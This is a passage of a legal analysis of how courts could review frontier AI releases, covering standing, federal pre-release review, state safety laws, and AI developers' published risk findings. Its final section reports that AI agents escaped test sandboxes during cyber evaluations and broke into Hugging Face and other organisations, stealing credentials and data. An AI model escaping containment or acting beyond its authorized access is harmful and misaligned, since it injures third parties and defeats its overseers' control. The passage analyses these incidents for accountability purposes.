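In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved a plan by University of California scientists to spray potato plants with bacteria they had altered to reduce frost damage. No NIH-approved experiment had yet deliberately released engineered organisms outdoors. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued before the spraying began. A judge halted the experiment in 1984, and in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) the D.C. Circuit upheld that part of his order.

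The group could identify a particular experiment that NIH had approved, and it argued that NIH had not adequately studied the environmental effects beforehand, as federal law required. The court could assess NIH's study without waiting for the experiment, and the group did not have to prove that the bacteria would escape and do damage.

NIH's approval mattered legally because its rules bound institutions that accepted its research money. A private company that took no NIH money could choose whether to follow them. If such a company had planned the same experiment and only informed NIH, the bacteria would have been just as dangerous, but the group would have had a much weaker case against the government.

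A similar dispute arose over alfalfa. In 2005 the Department of Agriculture let farmers plant a variety engineered to survive a common weedkiller. Growers of conventional alfalfa sued, and a judge found that the department should have prepared a full environmental study first. He cancelled the approval and barred the department from allowing even limited planting until it finished the study.

In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), which Justice Barrett recalled in *Bost*, the Supreme Court agreed that the growers had standing but struck down the ban on limited approvals as premature. Justice Alito reasoned that the department had not yet approved any limited planting, and that nobody could say whether such an approval would hurt the growers without knowing its terms. An approval might allow planting only far from their fields. If the department did issue an approval that threatened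 them, they could sue again and ask for emergency relief.

The D.C. Circuit similarly narrowed the judge's order in the bacteria case, striking out the part that stopped NIH from approving other releases. A plaintiff who challenged one AI licence should therefore not expect the order to cover the next one. If developers kept releasing models every few weeks, she would have to keep suing, unless she could show that the agency's whole procedure was unlawful.

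The alfalfa growers' lawsuit also shows that requiring a licence does not ensure that a challenge comes before release. Farmers had planted about 220,000 acres of the engineered crop before the judge stopped further planting in 2007. If an agency approved an open-weight model and the developer published it an hour later, the resident would be no better off than she is now. A licensing law would help her only if it required the agency to announce its decision publicly and the developer to wait after the announcement before releasing the model.

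### The federal review that began in 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to submit their models for government testing. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organizations that get it early to strengthen their defenses.

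Section 3(c) of the order disclaims compulsory licensing, and under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Presidents routinely include a clause like section 5(c). It would not protect an agency that broke a statute, but it means the resident could not sue merely because officials had ignored the order. She also could not sue the President under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that he is not an agency under that Act.

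Officials had to turn the order into a working framework by 1 August. They did so after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

Some of the contents have leaked. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a filing in the nonprofit's lawsuit for the records, collects the press reports. They describe a review of up to 30 days, during which the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs access to it and limits access by the developer's own staff. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. The framework reportedly covers only closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security.

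The framework leaves out open models, where early review would help most. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, Forrest (2026), a lawyer and former federal judge, warned in June that government action after release will not always work, particularly against open models. Forrest was writing about the Commerce Department's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which worked because Anthropic still controlled both models.

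### Protect Democracy's suit for the rules

A court would need to read the framework to apply *Bennett* to it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September, says, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The group had asked four federal bodies on 7 August for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and go to court if an agency improperly withholds them.

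Ripeness is a minor issue in a case like this. The law gives the requester a right to an answer by a deadline and lets the requester sue if the deadline is missed. Protect Democracy does not have to predict what any model will do, because its injury is the missing information.

The lawsuit for the records still faces a timing problem. The group told the court that new models were already going through the review, and that an ordinary lawsuit would finish only after several more releases, when the records would be of little use. It therefore asked for a preliminary injunction requiring the agencies to produce the records or justify withholding them by 30 September.

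The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the government said in a letter of 30 October that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and was withholding every page. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on the framework's legal authority. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the withholdings in the documents it reviewed.

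The government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption that covers only properly classified information. But in August, a White House official had reportedly defended the secrecy by saying that officials need not broadcast something just because it was unclassified. Protect Democracy could use that remark to challenge the exemption, although the government also relied on other exemptions.

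The remaining 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, identifying trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. Of everything on the list, these messages look most like government decisions. If Fresno's water utility had asked for early access to find and repair its own weaknesses, and officials had left it off the list of trusted partners, it might at least argue that someone had made a final decision about it. But the utility would be suing to get the model sooner, while the resident wants to stop the release.

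### If the government does not object

Suppose the developer submits its model, 30 days pass, and no official objects. As far as the public knows, the developer's legal position has not changed. It could have released the model on the first day, or skipped the review, without breaking any rule in the order. Waiting also gives it no known protection, and the Commerce Department could still restrict the model after launch. The review therefore seems to fail the second half of the *Bennett* test, because it doesn't settle anyone's rights. It may also fail the first half, because no official has decided anything.

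A statute can give legal force to an agency's silence. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must apply to the FDA, and it may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The company could not lawfully have started earlier, so the end of the 30 days changes what it may do. The AI order contains no prohibition, so silence under it does not change what a company may lawfully do.

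The best argument on the other side is that developers do not really have a choice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the order "voluntary in form" but emphasizes the extensive official process it sets up, including the classified tests and the review period. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy. Officials based the directive on an export-control power that nobody had used before to control access to a model. Another developer might reasonably conclude that it should submit its next model and wait for a favorable signal.

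*Bennett* gives this argument some support. Scalia recognized that the Service's supposedly advisory opinion had a powerful coercive effect on the Bureau, but he was explaining why the ranchers' injury came from the opinion. He found the opinion final because of its legal effect. Fear of what an official might do later usually does not meet the legal-effect requirement, and a judge could cite section 3(c) of the order as a reason to treat the review as optional.

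The answer could change if the secret seven pages contain a government promise not to impose export controls on a model that completes the review. A successful review would then resemble the favorable finding in *Hawkes*, and the resident could argue that it has legal consequences. She cannot make that argument while the pages remain secret.

The Commerce directive had obvious legal consequences, but it would not have helped a plaintiff seeking to block the models' release, because it stopped access to them. Even someone who opposed the directive would have struggled to challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act, because Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from the Act's judicial review provisions. A constitutional claim might survive.

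The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September gives a plaintiff still less to challenge. The companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which nobody can enforce in court. An auditor that a developer hires is not a federal agency, so its approval of a model would be a private opinion unless Congress made that approval a condition of release.

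### Bills in Congress and the Commission's powers in Europe

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to changing this. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer could not deploy such a system without taking part in the program and giving the department the information it requested. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

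The bill would require a developer to take part in testing, but the model would not need a passing grade before release, so the bill is not quite a licensing law, though people often discuss it as one. A developer could apparently cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and launch anyway. The resident would then have a damning government report but possibly no final decision to challenge, because the report would not have allowed or forbidden anything. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which Congress could turn into a true licence.

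The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the voluntary review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part. It identifies another bill, H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluations of some AI systems before deployment. That bill is mainly about discrimination, and arranging an evaluation is not the same as asking an agency for permission. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency and security testing. Any bill this Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

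The European Union does not license frontier models either, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against their developers. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93 it can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

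A restriction of this kind is a definite decision with legal consequences, so the developer could challenge it in the EU's courts. A European in the resident's position would find it much harder to challenge a decision to leave a model alone. Unless an EU decision is addressed to her, she must usually show that it concerns her directly and individually. In *Carvalho* (2021), families who said that the EU's climate targets were too weak lost on this ground, because climate change affects everyone. The courts would probably reject a claim about the threat from a widely available AI model for the same reason.

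The Commission's power also works best on a hosted model already on the market. Developers do not need permission to launch, so a European court has no approval to review before release.

### Licensing would also let developers sue early

A licensing law would give both the resident and developers a decision to contest, but developers would have much less trouble with standing. A company that had trained an expensive model and could not release it would have an obvious injury. Under *Abbott*, it might be able to challenge the licensing rules as soon as they forced it to change its plans, without waiting for a refusal.

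Mark and Scher expect such challenges to concern free speech and the agency's authority. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept a licensing system with proper procedural safeguards. They argue that Congress would have to pass a new statute, because an agency could not claim so much power under an old one. They worry that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. If an agency changed its tests every few months, developers might have a new rule to challenge each time.

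xAI sued over Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that on 27 April a magistrate judge stopped the state from enforcing the law until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, the governor signed a much narrower replacement, which takes effect in January 2027. The lawsuit does not fully explain the change, since a state working group had proposed the new language in March, but xAI avoided the original law without having to win its case.

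Developers can also defeat federal decisions that target them. After Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. *Power Moves* reports that Judge Rita Lin cancelled the designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, though a related case was still pending in the D.C. Circuit. A licensing agency that refused to license a model from a company the President disliked could expect a similar suit, and sometimes the company would deserve to win.

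These drawbacks are real, but they are not a strong reason for the resident to oppose licensing. Developers can already sue early over almost any law that forces them to spend money, including the state transparency laws, while she has no federal approval to challenge. Licensing would also favor her while a developer's lawsuit is pending. When xAI challenged Colorado's law, suspending the law left the company free to carry on. A developer that challenged the refusal of a licence would have to keep the model unreleased during the case, unless the judge suspended the refusal or the licensing law itself.

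Government approval of a model might make it harder for a plaintiff to recover damages later. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the maker of a catheter that had burst inside his artery. The Supreme Court rejected his main claims because the FDA had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding safety requirements. If Congress wrote a similar clause into an AI licensing law, and the agency approved a model that later helped someone shut down Fresno's water, the approval could defeat an injured person's claim for damages under California law.

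## Developers' legal duties and published risk findings before release

The Fresno resident has no federal approval to challenge, but she could look for a duty that the developer has already breached, a failure like the skipped procedures that Breyer discussed in *Ohio Forestry*. Her dispute would then be about a present breach, which a judge could assess by comparing the company's records with the statute.

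How much this helps her depends mostly on when the duty falls due and who may enforce it.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most duties on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write and publish their own safety rules, called a "frontier AI framework" (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*). The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more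 than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

The developer must also comply with the framework it has written, and this duty applies throughout development. If a developer promised in its framework to encrypt the weights of unreleased models but left them unencrypted, it would be breaking the law while the models were still in training.

SB 53's other main disclosure duty comes too late to help the resident. The developer must publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it is not in breach until it launches without one. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could break that rule long before release, but an outsider would need inside information to know.

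The original version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to replace most of it. The replacement, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law and omits the prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

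The replacement includes one duty that can apply before training. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a state office and paying a share of that office's costs. A company that trained a model there without filing would clearly be in breach from the first day. But the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the breach would not show whether the model was dangerous. A company that trained its model entirely in Texas might not have to file until it brought the model into New York.

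Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to file a similar statement from 2027 and follow a published framework from 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the country according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must describe any material departure from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audits should give outsiders better evidence than a company's own account, but an annual report could appear many months after a breach, and after the model's launch.

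| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Before training | No filing | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement |
| By launch | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Throughout development | Compliance with own framework | Compliance with own framework | Compliance with own framework |
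| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The resident cannot enforce any of this herself. New York and Illinois expressly deny private plaintiffs a right to sue over violations. In California, only the attorney general can recover the penalty (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The penalty would not stop a launch either, since $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

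California's attorney general may have a stronger tool in the state's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice. The attorney general's table of remedies lists injunctions for violations, and the law lets a judge restrain a company that only "proposes to engage" in such a practice. The attorney general could therefore, in principle, sue the week before a launch that would violate the developer's framework. He would sue in state court, where Article III does not apply, and would not have to show that the model threatened him personally.

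Courts have not settled whether a breach of SB 53 can support a suit of this kind. The penalty section does not mention injunctions, and a developer would argue that the legislature chose fines as the only remedy. In addition, a private plaintiff can use the unfair competition law only if she has lost money or property because of the unlawful practice, and the resident has so far lost neither.

### The bill that California rejected

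SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have given the attorney general a clearer basis for suing before release. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of SB 53. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so an attack on a city's water system could have qualified.

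The attorney general could have sued and asked for an injunction over a violation that had already hurt someone or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A judge would still have had to estimate the danger, but because the unreasonable risk would itself have been the violation, the state would not have had to wait for an attack or prove that one was certain. The bill did not let the resident sue for herself, so she would have had to persuade the attorney general to act.

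Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". That objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models*, state that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The sections that a court can enforce require developers to follow their own rules and be honest about them, but do not require that care.

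### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as "High" risk for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

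OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

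The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not say whether it was investigating the claim.

A court could decide fairly easily what OpenAI's framework meant, since judges often interpret ambiguous documents. It would have more trouble deciding whether the model had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI has no definitive test for it and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Even a claim about a present breach can therefore require a judge to resolve a difficult technical question about what a model can do.

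The dispute also arose too late for a suit to prevent the release. OpenAI published its interpretation of the rule on the day it released the model, so nobody outside the company could have contested that interpretation beforehand.

A developer can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could apparently drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later, so long as it said nothing misleading in the meantime. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law sets a low minimum standard because a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and revise it as needed.

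SB 53 gives a company's promises some legal force. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon released a coding model in violation of it. SB 53 was not in force then, but if a large developer did the same now, the attorney general could sue for penalties.

### Why a broken statute is not enough in federal court

If the legislature amended SB 53 to let any Californian sue over a breach, a resident could bring a claim in state court, but a federal court might still decline to hear it.

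In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a website that compiles profiles of people. He alleged that his profile falsely described him as a well-off married man in his fifties with children, a job and a graduate degree. A federal statute required reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and allowed individuals to sue agencies that did not. The Ninth Circuit found that he had standing because the website had violated his own statutory rights.

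The Supreme Court sent the case back. Justice Alito wrote that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury even when a statute lets him sue. He found it hard to see how anybody would be harmed if an agency skipped a required procedure and the only result was a wrong zip code. He added that a risk of real harm can sometimes be concrete enough. The Ninth Circuit later decided that the errors in Robins's profile met that standard.

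*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made the rule stricter. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had labeled people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their first and last names matched names on a government list. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing the label, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. The company had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the relevant period. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that those 1,853 people could sue over the inaccurate label but the other 6,332 could not, although TransUnion had handled their files in the same careless way. Kavanaugh compared the files of the 6,332 to a defamatory letter left in its author's desk drawer.

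An unreleased model is in some ways like that letter. If the developer breaks its framework during training but does not release the model, the resident may have suffered no harm. She has one advantage over the 6,332 class members, who sought damages, because she could seek an injunction. Kavanaugh accepted that a plaintiff can do so to prevent a future harm that is sufficiently imminent and substantial. But she would still have to show that an attack on Fresno's water is likely enough, and the broken promise does not establish that by itself.

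She would probably lose even under Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent, which three other justices joined. He would have let people sue when someone violated a duty owed to them personally, without proving further harm. TransUnion owed each consumer a duty to handle her file properly. A developer owes its duty to follow its safety framework to the public as a whole, and Thomas thought a plaintiff suing over that kind of duty had traditionally needed to show damage of her own.

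The leniency for procedural rights that Judge Otake mentioned in *Hunt* might not help either. A plaintiff still needs a concrete interest that the skipped procedure endangers, and it is doubtful that a state law can entitle her to this leniency in federal court. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the Supreme Court said that states cannot give people who lack standing "a ticket to the federal courthouse."

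### What the finding on Astra proved

A developer's breach of a legal duty can show wrongdoing without showing that the resident is in danger. The developer's own risk finding is evidence of danger, though not necessarily of wrongdoing. The developer has no reason to exaggerate the risk, and courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra are a good test of how much published risk findings can prove. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It designated the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September.

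The August statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rested on preliminary tests and under *Clapper* the resident has to prove the danger herself. It is still much better than the vague allegations in *Hunt*, since it is about a named model and a definite capability.

The September finding was firmer. OpenAI described tests in which Astra built an attack on a well-defended web browser that could run commands on the computer when someone opened a file. Astra also found several flaws in an operating system and combined them to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user account. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing in court that Astra's ability to do these things was speculative.

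In the invented example of the resident, this finding would establish two of the five steps, namely that the developer had trained the model and that the model had a dangerous capability. If the probabilities of the other three steps stayed the same, her risk would more than double, from about one in 900 to one in 400, but it would still be very far from substantial.

The remaining steps concern safeguards, misuse and the victim. OpenAI could cite much of its September announcement in arguing about safeguards. The company believed that its protections reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and the published attack results came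 from a version with more cyber access than ordinary users would get.

The resident's expert could point out that an 8.5 percent failure rate is not very comforting when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Attempts are not really independent, though, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring to catch what the model fails to refuse. The calculation shows why a judge would want the full test results, which were not due until launch.

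The finding may matter more for triggering a legal duty than as evidence of injury. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development and before release. California's SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow the framework, although Fortune (2026) calls it "an internal policy". If the company had found Astra to be Critical and continued developing it without the required protections, it would have broken a legal duty while the model was still unreleased. The attorney general could then have pointed to a specific danger and breach. Nothing OpenAI published shows that this happened, and the pause it announced on 7 August was meant to prevent it.

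Even a strong case would have been hard to bring in time. Astra's release began 27 days after the first statement and two days after the designation. A restraining order granted on 7 August and extended once would have expired on 4 September, a day after the release began. But on 7 August OpenAI had not announced a release date and was still testing the safeguards, so it could have argued that no harm was imminent. By 1 September it had said the release would come soon, but the resident would then have had about two days to find a lawyer, file a suit and persuade a judge.

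### Whether lawsuits would make developers say less

The main objection to treating risk findings as a trigger for lawsuits is that developers would stop publishing them. SB 53 lets developers wait until launch to publish a model's risk assessments. OpenAI said it shared the August finding for transparency. If the announcement had led to a lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have advised it to wait until launch next time, and the public would have lost 27 days of warning. Fresno's water utility could have used that time to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

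A rule that exposed developers to suits because of what they disclosed would also burden the wrong companies. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them, and the rule would not expose them to suits over those incidents.

More worryingly, developers might test less, or set their danger thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds in a framework but lets them choose what those thresholds are. KQED cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, which found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Competition may explain these changes better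 than fear of lawsuits, but they show how easily a company can back out of a commitment that becomes inconvenient.

The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar objection in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992). An injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety meetings, and the company argued that disclosure would make such meetings less frank. The court reasoned that companies already have strong reasons to review their safety, including the wish to avoid accidents and lawsuits, and would rarely stop because a plaintiff might read the results.

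That reasoning applies fairly well to testing. A developer needs to know whether its model can break out of its own network, even if a plaintiff might use the answer. Hiding a serious finding is also risky, since California allows punitive damages against a company that consciously disregards other people's safety, and SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The reasoning applies less well to early publication, because the company in *Dowling* had to hand over its minutes after an accident, whereas OpenAI chose to announce its finding before anything had gone wrong with Astra.

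Requiring developers to publish their risk findings would deal with this better than trusting them to do so voluntarily. Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted more rules from the state. If California required every large developer to announce a Critical finding within, say, five days, and to wait a month before release, a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent. It could still avoid making the finding, so the state would also need some control over the tests and thresholds.

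Courts could reduce the problem without a new law by requiring a plaintiff to show both a risk finding and that the developer lacked the safeguards its framework required. A company that reported a danger and dealt with it would then have little to fear from its own announcement, while one that released the model anyway would be much more exposed to a lawsuit. This rule would be harder for plaintiffs to use. The resident would have read about Astra's capabilities in the news, but she would probably need a whistleblower or an auditor to learn that a safeguard was missing.

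## Harm done while a model is still being trained or tested

A company that an AI model has already hacked can point to an actual injury rather than a predicted one. In 2026, models broke into several outside organizations during testing by their developers, in most cases before release. If one of those tests had cut off Fresno's water, the resident could have sued for her losses before the model was released.

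The tests measured how well the models could hack. Developers run such tests with some safeguards switched off to learn what the underlying model can do before deciding how to protect the public version. The model should attack only a practice target inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

### The incidents

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to one of these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of another company and misused an account on another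 service. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only Hugging Face customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

Anthropic then checked its own records. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Anthropic models had got into three organizations' systems. An outside contractor had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January.

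| Model | Release status | Victim | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | OpenAI did not intend to release it | Hugging Face and users of two other services | Control of servers, stolen credentials and code |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Commercial model, tested with fewer safeguards | Hugging Face | Private test data copied to a public page |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | In testing before release | Third parties | Unauthorized access |
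| Claude Opus 4.7 | In testing before release | A company that shared its name with the fictional target | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred database rows |
| Claude Mythos 5 | In testing before release | 15 systems, one of them a security company's | Malicious software, stolen credentials |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Unreleased | One company | Break-in to an online application |

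The entries for Opus and Mythos are based on Anthropic's statement that all four incidents happened in tests it regularly runs before release. When Anthropic disclosed the first three, Opus 4.7 was already public and selected partners already had Mythos 5, so anyone who wanted to use those break-ins to stop either launch would have learned of them too late.

In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. According to Business Today, Google has also disclosed unauthorized access during a cyber evaluation.

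### What a breached company can sue for

A breached company has already spent money investigating the attack, replacing credentials and rebuilding systems. That spending is a concrete injury, and a claim for damages over it is ripe even if the developer never releases the model. The company could also use the suit to demand the developer's internal test records, which outsiders rarely see before a launch.

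Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most such suits to allege negligence, meaning that the developer failed to guard against a foreseeable harm. Hugging Face has good evidence for a negligence claim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI suspended the affected service on 5 July but resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

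OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company was already monitoring much of its other work this way, but not these tests. A plaintiff would argue that OpenAI had a suitable precaution and did not use it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets a victim sue for compensation and an injunction if, for example, the losses reach $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face could probably show losses that large easily, but it would have trouble proving intent. The Act's provisions on break-ins require intentional access without authorization, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay in the sandbox.

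In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company can be liable under the Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Act would ordinarily prohibit a person from doing what the agents did, but notes that no individual operator directed them. The Act also bars civil suits over negligently designed software, which OpenAI could cite if the real complaint was about a badly built sandbox.

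Schneier asks how this differs from the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. A federal appeals court upheld the student's conviction under the Act, although he had not meant to do damage. But he had deliberately sent his program to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from them. Hugging Face could answer that the agents were OpenAI's tools and that one of them had described the attack as "arguably unauthorized." It is unclear whether an agent's reasoning can count as its developer's intent.

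Another route is California's computer-crime statute, which lets the owner of a computer sue anyone who knowingly accesses it, or causes access to it, without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that since January 2026, a developer cannot defend itself in California by saying that its AI "autonomously caused the harm." LASST relies on both laws in its suit over the attack, but they would better suit a claim by Hugging Face, because the ban on this defense covers harm "to the plaintiff." Even Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because the ban only removes a defense.

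As of early October 2026, there was no public report that any of the breached organizations had sued. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded the agents' records and a $100 million commitment from OpenAI but did not file a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face then indicated that it would not take legal action. LASST's founder gave this as one reason for suing, in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Anthropic has not named its victims, so advocates cannot easily approach them. The federal Act gives victims two years to sue, so any of them could still do so.

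### Why a past injury does not guarantee an injunction

Damages would compensate the company for the July break-in, but they would not stop the next test. To get an injunction, the company must show that the developer is likely to injure it again.

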